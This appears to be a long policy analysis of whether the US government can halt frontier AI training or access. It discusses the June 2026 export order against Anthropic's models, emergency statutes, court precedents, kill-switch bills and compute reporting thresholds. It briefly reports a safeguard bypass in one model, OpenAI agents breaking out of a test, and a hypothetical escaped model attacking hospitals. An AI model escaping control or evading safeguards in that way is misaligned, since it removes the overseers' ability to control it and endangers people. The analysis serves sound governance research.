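Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had turned down a request and received an order the same day, which OpenAI's executives surely noticed. One person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." The order may therefore have made later requests more effective, although holding back a new product, as OpenAI was asked to do, is also easier than withdrawing one that customers already use.

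### How an export control works inside the country

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, the law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

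New export rules usually go through a period of public comment. The department can avoid this delay by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

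Bloomberg, not the department, published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cites. One is a regulation on military-intelligence use by users from certain countries, including China and Russia. This regulation fits the order badly, because the order covered foreigners of every nationality and did not explain what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. The other is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

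It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. Sending someone the weights probably would be, but Fable's users sent and received text while the weights stayed on the company's servers. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that they did not already cover it.

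The government could reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on large numbers of its answers. It could also argue that an answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop something on the control list, such as certain hacking tools. This second argument would support a ban on particular answers better than a ban on two whole models. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground".

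Anthropic did not sue, and no court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose Canadian staff had lost access to the models, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order but dropped the case once the models were back online, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. thezvi thinks Anthropic would probably have won if a judge had considered the substance of the case, but that reaching that stage would have been difficult and a lawsuit could have ended the negotiations.

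Much of the evidence remains unpublished, including Amazon's report and the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which tests supported the order, who ran them, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

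### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. Anthropic had also said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post by the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that a company that keeps advertising its product as a weapon should expect officials to believe it eventually.

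In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the legal version of this case: export law has always covered intangible technology, and it exists to govern capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. It later tested at least eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Neither the tests nor Moussouris's assessment is fully independent, because Anthropic ran the tests and gave her the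 report, but the government has published nothing that contradicts either.

A short suspension was defensible, because a harmless demonstration can still reveal a broken safeguard and officials had to judge quickly how much else might get through. That does not explain why the order also covered Mythos, when the reported weakness was in Fable's safeguards, or why it applied to one company already in a dispute with the Pentagon. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that a nationality rule makes little sense for a cloud service, since any American could pass the model's answers to a foreigner.

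thezvi takes a position between the two sides. The government needs to be able to take such a model offline and deserves some deference in an emergency, and Anthropic should have complied with the first request while it argued. But the evidence did not justify the order. The published record supports that view better than it supports Sacks's. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair process.

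### A precedent for halting training?

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and there is no public sign that any training run stopped. The lack of any announcement is weak evidence on its own, because Anthropic took months to disclose that it had interrupted training earlier in the year. But the order was about who could use the two models, so it gave Anthropic no reason to stop training others, and the company trained the new classifier while the order was in force.

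Compliance was also easy to check, because millions of people could see that Fable was offline. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a training run had stopped.

The order shut out Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can identify its users' nationality, it could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans. A training run has no users, and it is doubtful that export law reaches training done by Americans inside the United States.

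Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to settle. A private funding round in May had valued it at $965 billion, and it had just filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that an open fight with the administration could have spoiled the sale. A halt to frontier training would have to bind several developers at once, and any of them might sue.

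### Barring foreign staff

The ban on access by Anthropic's own foreign employees was the part of the order that came closest to restricting training. It also has the firmest legal basis. Employees who work directly with a model's weights are handling the technology itself, so both Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein regard their access as the clearest case of a deemed export.

American developers depend heavily on people from abroad. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a CSET figure in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. An order could bar a smaller share, because many of those researchers are now citizens or permanent residents. The companies do not publish their own numbers.

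Licences would not solve the problem quickly, because each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the department decides. Administration officials had already suggested barring foreign employees at American developers from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the AI executive order the president signed on 2 June.

Even a ban of that kind would probably not end a run that had already started, because pre-training is largely automatic and the remaining engineers could deal with most faults. The ban would have more effect on post-training, which is labour-intensive, and on preparations for the next run. Anthropic's experience is consistent with this. Its foreign staff had no access to the two models from 12 to 26 June, yet the company had a new safeguard ready by the end of the month, though building the safeguard was a much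 smaller job than training a frontier model, and those employees could still use Anthropic's other models.

A long ban could also push researchers out of the country. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the June order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. An American halt would not apply to developers there, who could hire them immediately.

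## Whether US law lets the government stop a training run

The United States is the main example of a distributed system. A halt would have to cover at least eight companies, including five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) and three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle). Government power is also divided. The Commerce Department controls exports, the president can declare emergencies, only Congress can create new powers, federal judges can suspend an order within hours, and the states pass their own AI laws.

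Congress has never expressly given anyone the power to stop a training run. A president who wanted to stop one in late 2026 would have to rely on a law written for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did in June when it used export law to take two of Anthropic's models offline. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by a legal research group, examines whether such laws could together support a full licensing system for frontier AI. It concludes that they could not, but finds several that might support part of one.

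### The Defense Production Act

The most promising of these laws is the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and modelled it on the emergency powers of the Second World War, according to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025). Those powers included the one used to close the gold mines in 1942.

Under the act's priorities power, the president can make a company fill certain contracts before others. Officials could place a priority order for computing with a cloud company, which would have to displace other customers, including a developer in the middle of a training run. The government would have to pay for the computing. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for the equivalent of one H100 chip, taking over the whole New Carlisle site would cost about $34 million a day. A court might also ask whether the government needed the computing or only wanted to deny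 it to someone else.

The Defense Production Act's allocation power, which allows the president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence, comes closer to letting the government halt training. LawAI suggests that officials could reserve chips for companies that met licensing conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous frontier models, though it thinks this would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid pandemic, officials used the priorities power to increase production of masks and ventilators.

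The act also bars the president from using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. A government that wanted the chips to sit idle would struggle to justify that finding. By contrast, the War Production Board closed gold mines in 1942 because it wanted the miners for other work.

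Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand records and inspect premises, which can help officials find a training run but does not let them stop it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 apparently relied on section 705 to make developers report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Section 708 gives companies a defence against antitrust suits if they voluntarily agree on a joint plan and the president approves it. LawAI gives the example of an agreement to pause or pace the growth of training runs. This would suit developers who say they would slow down if their competitors did, but it would not be quick. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did not conclude such an agreement on medical supplies for the pandemic until August 2020.

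An allocation order could be much faster, perhaps taking days, because presidents have already delegated the power to six agencies. But the act is temporary. Congress let it lapse in 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, and the last long renewal ran only to September 2025. A halt under the act would depend on a later extension and could end when that extension expired.

### Emergency economic powers

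The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or a foreign national. The president must first declare an emergency that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. LawAI reports that IEEPA was the sole or main statute behind 65 of 71 declared emergencies. An order can take effect as soon as the president signs it.

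The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is poorly suited to a halt because it covers transactions that involve a foreign interest, and an American company that trains a model in Indiana with its own staff is not obviously engaged in one. It would work better against a foreign developer that rents American machines. The Biden administration relied on it to propose a rule that would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs.

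Congress has also exempted "informational materials" from IEEPA, in provisions known as the Berman Amendments. It is unclear whether a model's weights qualify, but a court has already blocked a software ban because of the exemption. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to ban dealings with the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. On 27 September, hours before the ban on new downloads was due to start, a federal judge blocked it because it probably violated the exemption.

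The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA again in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The ruling did not affect the power to prohibit foreign transactions, so a president could still cut a developer off from foreign customers, investors and chip suppliers. This would hurt the company but would not stop a training run on chips it already had.

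A less obvious option is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president, in a war or national emergency, close or take control of devices that emit radio-frequency radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Computers emit such radiation, and LawAI thinks the definition could arguably cover most data centres. But it calls such a use completely unprecedented and doubts that courts would accept it. A president who invoked the section could act immediately, but would probably face a legal challenge the same day.

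### Export controls

Export controls can take effect immediately, as they did for Anthropic in June. But they apply to training inside the United States mainly when foreign employees handle the weights, and barring those employees probably would not stop a run already under way.

Export law could do more to keep a halted run from resuming abroad. A developer under an American halt might try to copy its partly trained weights to a foreign data centre and continue there. The Commerce Department can put proprietary software on its control list, and in January 2025 it issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but it could issue a similar one.

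A separate set of controls bars Americans, wherever they are, from giving "support" to certain foreign activities without a licence, including work on weapons of mass destruction and some countries' military intelligence. The regulations define support to include any contract, service or employment that a person knows may assist the activity. LawAI reports that the department can extend these controls with an "is informed" letter, the kind it sent to Anthropic. The controls could therefore make it illegal for American engineers to finish a run in some countries, but the department would have to connect the run to one of the listed activities, and general worries about a model's capabilities would not be enough.

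Export control regulations generally do not cover software that its developer has published without restrictions, so they mostly do not apply to open models. A company could, in principle, escape an export control by publishing the model's weights first, which would defeat the government's effort to contain the model.

### Injunctions

The government could instead ask a federal judge to order a developer to stop. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, before the developer has appeared in court. The government would still have to name a legal duty that the training run violated.

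The Federal Trade Commission might be able to stop a training run under consumer law, which lets it act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, including those only likely to cause harm. LawAI notes that in several settlements the commission has made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. That is probably the nearest an American regulator has come to undoing a training run. But those cases were about personal data, and a lawsuit over the dangers of an unfinished model would need a new and contestable theory of how it harmed consumers.

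Judges have occasionally granted the government an injunction on more general grounds. In 1895 the Supreme Court upheld one against the leaders of a railway strike, relying on the government's authority over the mails and interstate commerce. In 1971 it refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and several justices noted that Congress had not authorised such an order. A judge who saw strong evidence that a model was about to cause serious harm might well order its developer to stop. The order would generally bind only that developer and those working with it, so halting all developers would require a separate case against each one.

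### How scholars read these powers

Rinehart (2024), in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, looked for a legal basis for the six-month pause that an open letter had proposed a year earlier. He found no clear provision in the Defense Production Act or the emergency powers that would let the president stop a domestic AI system, and concluded that Congress would probably have to write such a provision.

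Mehra goes further, arguing that the Defense Production Act exists to increase the supply of things the country needs for its defence, and that even the reporting duties in the 2023 order exceeded it. She objects in particular to using the act against speculative future threats. LawAI considers the argument that the act is "about production… not restriction" legally dubious, because the act defines national defence so broadly. Official guidance extends the act's powers to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, and frontier models might contribute to all of these.

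LawAI and Rinehart disagree less than they seem to. LawAI collects powers that could each cover some part of a licensing system, including some it expects nobody to use, while Rinehart looks for a clear power to stop AI. The law could contain many usable partial powers and still no clear one. For a government in a hurry, the clear power matters most, because a judge could reject any inference drawn from an old statute.

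Events since then have supported both sides. LawAI predicted that the government would soon use export controls on AI in new ways, and it did so in the June order, which shows that officials will stretch an old law. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and need not defer to an agency's reading. That decision and the tariff ruling make an ambitious reading of the Defense Production Act or IEEPA less likely to survive a lawsuit.

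### The steel seizure case

American courts judge disputes of this kind by *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman cited no statute and relied on his constitutional powers as president and commander-in-chief. The companies sued at once. A district judge ruled for them three weeks later, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills during the appeal. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three.

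Justice Black's majority opinion held that the president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that Truman had neither. Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress has done.

- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, because it combines his own powers with everything that Congress can delegate.
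- **Congress has been silent.** The president has only his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The result may depend on "the imperatives of events" more than on legal theory.
- **Congress has opposed the action, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and courts uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

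Jackson thought Congress had implicitly opposed the steel seizure, because it had passed laws on seizing property and Truman had followed none of them. Justice Frankfurter added that in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

### An order to stop every run above 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a president orders every company in the United States to end any training run above 10^26 FLOP by midnight tomorrow and tells cloud companies to cut off any customer that continues.

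If the order cited the allocation power in the Defense Production Act, the government would argue that Congress had authorised it. The court would then decide whether a power to allocate facilities includes a power to forbid one use of them. The 1942 gold mine order is a good precedent for the government, since officials used a similar power to do almost exactly that. But that order was based on a wartime shortage. An order whose stated purpose was to prevent a dangerous technology from being built would be much harder to justify under that power. A court that rejected it would probably then consider what the president could do without Congress.

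If the order cited IEEPA, it would fail as applied to purely domestic runs. Any part that restricted informational materials would also directly conflict with the statute's exemption for them, which would put the president in the weakest of Jackson's categories.

Without a statute authorizing it, the order would fall into the zone of twilight, because Congress has not forbidden a halt to training either. Several pending bills would create a power to stop AI models, but an unpassed bill is poor evidence of what Congress wants. The outcome would depend heavily on the emergency. If a model still in training had escaped and was attacking hospitals, it is hard to imagine a judge ordering the government to let the developer continue training it. If the only evidence were worrying test results at one company, a judge would probably release the other companies from the order, and perhaps that company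 too.

An order can take effect for weeks before a court strikes it down. Truman's government held the steel mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful. That is more than half the length of the training run that produced GPT-4. In the TikTok case, however, a judge blocked the ban before it began. A president who issued a legally doubtful order could expect it to halt training for anywhere from no time to about two months.

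A 2025 ruling, *Trump v. CASA*, limits the power of a single judge to block a government policy for everyone, so a judge would normally protect only the companies that had sued. If OpenAI sued and won but Google had not sued, OpenAI could train while Google remained bound. No developer could accept that for long, so they would all sue, probably within days of one another, even those that privately welcomed a pause.

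### Speech, hearings and compensation

Even a clear statute would face constitutional objections, starting with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Rinehart cites John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who sees a good but untested argument that the amendment gives a company the right to train a model on data it has lawfully gathered. The argument draws on 1990s lawsuits over export controls on encryption software. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court treated source code as speech and ruled against the controls, but later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

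The main reply is that weights differ from source code. LawAI points out that weights instruct a computer and people cannot read them, so they look more like a machine part than a message. A compute threshold also applies regardless of a model's output, and courts are much more tolerant of rules that restrict speech only incidentally. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and still upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The 2020 ban on the app had relied on a general emergency power, but the law that survived came from Congress, which named the app and gave national-security reasons.

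The First Amendment objection seems weaker against a halt to training than against a ban on publishing a finished model. The amendment's drafters most feared government bans on publication. Stopping a computation above a certain size is closer to regulating a factory, although a company could fairly respond that a model, unlike a factory's products, can write essays.

The Fifth Amendment requires due process, usually notice and a hearing, before the government takes away someone's property. LawAI's commentary on later legislation describes the June order's lack of due process for Anthropic as a serious problem, whether or not the decision was wise. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Gillibrand's office criticises the administration's approach as ad hoc and unpredictable, and suggests that it will push customers towards Chinese open models.

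In an emergency, however, the hearing can come afterwards. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a surface mine immediately if they found an imminent danger. The law gave the mine's owner a decision on temporary relief within five days. A similar statute for AI training could allow a fast halt and still treat the developer fairly. A halt that applied to every run above a stated size might require even less process, because courts do not normally require individual hearings for a general rule.

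The third objection is that a halt would take property without compensation. Under *Central Eureka*, the gold mine case, the government generally owes nothing for temporarily forbidding one use of a property in wartime. The Supreme Court ruled similarly in peacetime in 2002, holding that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A pause of a few months would probably cost the Treasury little, unless officials used the idle chips themselves. Owners usually claim compensation afterward, so such a claim would not delay a halt.

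### Voluntary review in 2026

The president's own policy in 2026 has relied on voluntary review. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to submit frontier models to the government 30 days before full public release. According to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, officials assess a model's hacking abilities and may designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer and the government then choose trusted partners who get access before the public. The consulting firm ML Strategies notes that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or distributing a model.

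The order covers release, not training. It also poses no legal obstacle to a halt, because a president can quickly revoke an executive order.

The details are in a separate framework that the administration had still not published by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the system has become licensing in practice, citing OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-5.6 back until the administration cleared it. The September 2026 accord with six companies does not change the legal position, because such an agreement binds only the companies that sign it and cannot give officials a statutory power that Congress has withheld.

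*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, more recently, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors working inside a company might learn about a dangerous run while it was still going on and could tell the government, but the government's powers to stop it would be as doubtful as before.

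### The bills in Congress

Several bills would supply a clearer power. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

The AI Kill Switch Act is the narrowest proposal. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

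The bill's main trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes this as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. That could include an unreleased model that misbehaves in testing, as OpenAI's did. It would not obviously include a model that had done nothing wrong yet, so the bill would do little to help a government stop a run as a precaution. The bill's power would also depend on detailed rules. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would first have to decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

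A company that ignored a shutdown order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. If it defied the order for the last forty days of a training run, it would owe at most $800 million, about 2% of the cost of the New Carlisle data centre. A company that expected the finished model to be worth billions might pay the penalty rather than stop training.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and the House sent it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte's name on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* gives the July bill's purpose as federal oversight of both the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer in the face of an imminent catastrophic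 risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Given the bill's purpose, such an order might cover training. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the July text, concludes that the government would see much more than it does now but could still act only on large events.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true licensing system, in which developers needed government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize the administration's current practice. Developers could still train any model before seeking approval, although the risk of refusal might discourage them from spending the money.

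Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating training. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the bill in November and later a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast capabilities grew or restrict the "inputs to the development of frontier models". The most obvious input is computing power, so CAISI could presumably cap the size of a training run.

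The bill would almost immediately give the commerce secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes this as a "targeted" power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. By then, a developer could reach the same capability with between a fifth and less than a four-hundredth of the computing, based on the range of estimates Barnett cites for improvements in training methods. Any computing cap Congress had in mind when it passed the bill would therefore be badly out of date.

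Bernie Sanders's bill would act on training most directly. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also temporarily pause advanced AI development. Congress itself would order that pause, so no official would first have to find that there was an emergency. The bill looks unlikely to pass, but half of American adults in one poll said that development should be paused (cited in Frazier, 2026, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*).

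| Measure | Does it reach training? | Who could give the order? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No, voluntary review before release | Nobody | Signed in June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only where a model has caused an emergency | Homeland security secretary | After passage and agency rules |
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly, in an emergency | Commerce secretary | After passage |
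| MONITOR Act | No, approval before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | After passage |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Commerce secretary in an emergency, CAISI for standing limits | Emergency orders soon after passage, most other measures 18 months later |
| Sanders bill | Yes | Congress, through the law itself | After passage |

The bills would put the power in different departments, which is typical of a distributed system. An earlier proposal, from the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have made the Energy Department responsible for mandatory testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Frazier complains that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Giving the power to a single department probably matters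 more for speed than which department gets it. If two secretaries could each order a halt under different legal standards, a developer would have good reason to ask for clarification while the run continued.

### The states

None of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would override stronger state laws, so states could still act alone. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. In November, California was working out how to implement its 2025 act, SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices will matter well beyond its borders. But SB 53 is a disclosure law, and recommendations on how to implement it cannot give California the power to stop training.

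Californian lawmakers proposed stronger measures on 7 December. Their package would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium would restrict development directly, but it might not cover an ordinary large training run directed by people.

California has an unusual advantage because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. But the largest data centres are in other states, and a developer would surely argue that California cannot regulate training in Indiana or Texas. The federal government might well support the developer. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so a Californian moratorium could be in litigation for its first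 months.

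## What the US government can see and physically shut down

An order to stop training is of little use unless officials know which companies are training large models and where. In 2024 the US government collected some of this information by law, but it no longer does. It now relies mainly on what the companies choose to disclose and on evidence of large data centres in sales records, power contracts and satellite images.

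### The lapsed reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies training very large models and from anyone who owned a very large cluster of chips. The thresholds were 10^26 FLOP for a model's training and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP per second for a data centre (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

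The training threshold measures how much computing has gone into a model, while the cluster threshold measures how fast a set of machines could work, so each covers cases the other misses. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, would just reach the cluster threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second. A cluster half that size would not have to be reported as a cluster, but at 40% of its top speed it could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days, and the developer would then have had to report the model.

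Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The department began with a mandatory survey of developers on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order.

That September the department proposed to replace the survey with quarterly reports, each covering the past quarter's activity and anything planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). A company that no longer met the thresholds would have to keep reporting until it had filed seven consecutive reports with nothing new. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* adds that the cluster rule applied only to chips on a network of 300 gigabits per second or faster. Network speed matters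 because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results.

The department's stated purpose was to ensure that the defence industry could get safe, reliable and secure AI models. The proposal would have given officials an up-to-date list of the largest runs and clusters in the country, but it would not have given anyone the power to stop a run.

The department had not made the proposal final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

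### When a report comes too late

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and on average gets 40% of that speed out of them. The cluster's useful speed is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that speed the run passes 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^26 in about 29 days. After 90 days it reaches about 3.1 × 10^26.

If the developer had to report the run only when it passed 10^26, officials would have about two months left to act. A quarterly report on past training could come much later. A 90-day run that starts on 1 January ends on 31 March, the last day of the quarter, so the report would describe a finished model. A run that started in mid-February would still have about six weeks left in early April. But the department planned to follow each report with questions, and Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes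 Reporting Requirements* notes that companies would have had 30 days to answer them. The run would be nearly over by the time officials had read the answers.

Reports on planned training would have helped far more. A report for the quarter ending in September would have covered plans up to the end of March, so officials could have known about the January run almost three months before it began. That would have given them enough time to question the developer, find a legal basis for an order and work out which cloud company to call.

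Even reports covering six months of plans would miss some runs at the largest sites. At the same efficiency, the New Carlisle data centre could complete a 10^26-operation run in about four days, so a developer could decide on a run in the first week of January, finish it the following week and report it in April.

The obvious remedy is to require developers to notify the government before each large run. Belfield proposes this as a first stage, followed by a risk assessment and perhaps eventually by official approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. He argues that the burden would be small because developers spend a long time planning these runs and, as of 2024, carried out only one or two a year. This argument still holds for the largest runs, but it is weaker for runs at 10^26, which are becoming common.

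### What the law requires now

No general federal law now requires a developer to tell the government that it is training a model, or a data centre owner to say how many AI chips it has. The nearest substitute is a set of testing agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course, Increasing Oversight of AI* lists new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, but none with Meta. The agreements provide for tests before a company deploys a model, but most of the training is usually over by then.

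California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish certain safety information when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

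Neither law requires notice of a training run, so a California official might learn that an unreleased model had caused an incident without ever having been told that its training had begun. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that both laws place duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would also have covered the companies that supply the computing power. A government would want information from those suppliers to check a developer's account of a run.

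Several federal proposals would follow the state laws' approach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft Great American AI Act, which included incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent checks on developers. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would require transparency and incident reports from any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a leading developer proposed writing the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding the states. Copying those laws would give federal officials a better record of incidents but would not warn them of new training runs.

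In a crisis, the president could order another mandatory survey if the Defense Production Act were still in force. Officials took 88 days to send out the last one, about as long as GPT-4 took to train. A second should be faster because they could reuse the questions.

Officials could also telephone the companies. Five developers and three cloud companies probably account for nearly all the very large training runs in the country, and each knows what it is running. If they answered honestly, officials could have a fairly complete list in a day or two, though checking the answers would be harder.

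### Traces of a large cluster

Chip sales are probably the best place to start, because few companies make advanced AI chips. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. They rate secure hardware for verifying a chip's location remotely as much less ready, with no working prototype. Sales records alone show who bought the chips, but not whether the buyer has since moved them or rented them to someone else.

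Cloud bills come closer to showing who is using the chips. Renting 100,000 chips for 90 days would cost a developer about $430 million, assuming $2 an hour for each chip, and the cloud company would know which customer placed the order. But the bill does not show whether the customer is training a model or serving users, and there is no bill when Google or Meta trains on its own machines.

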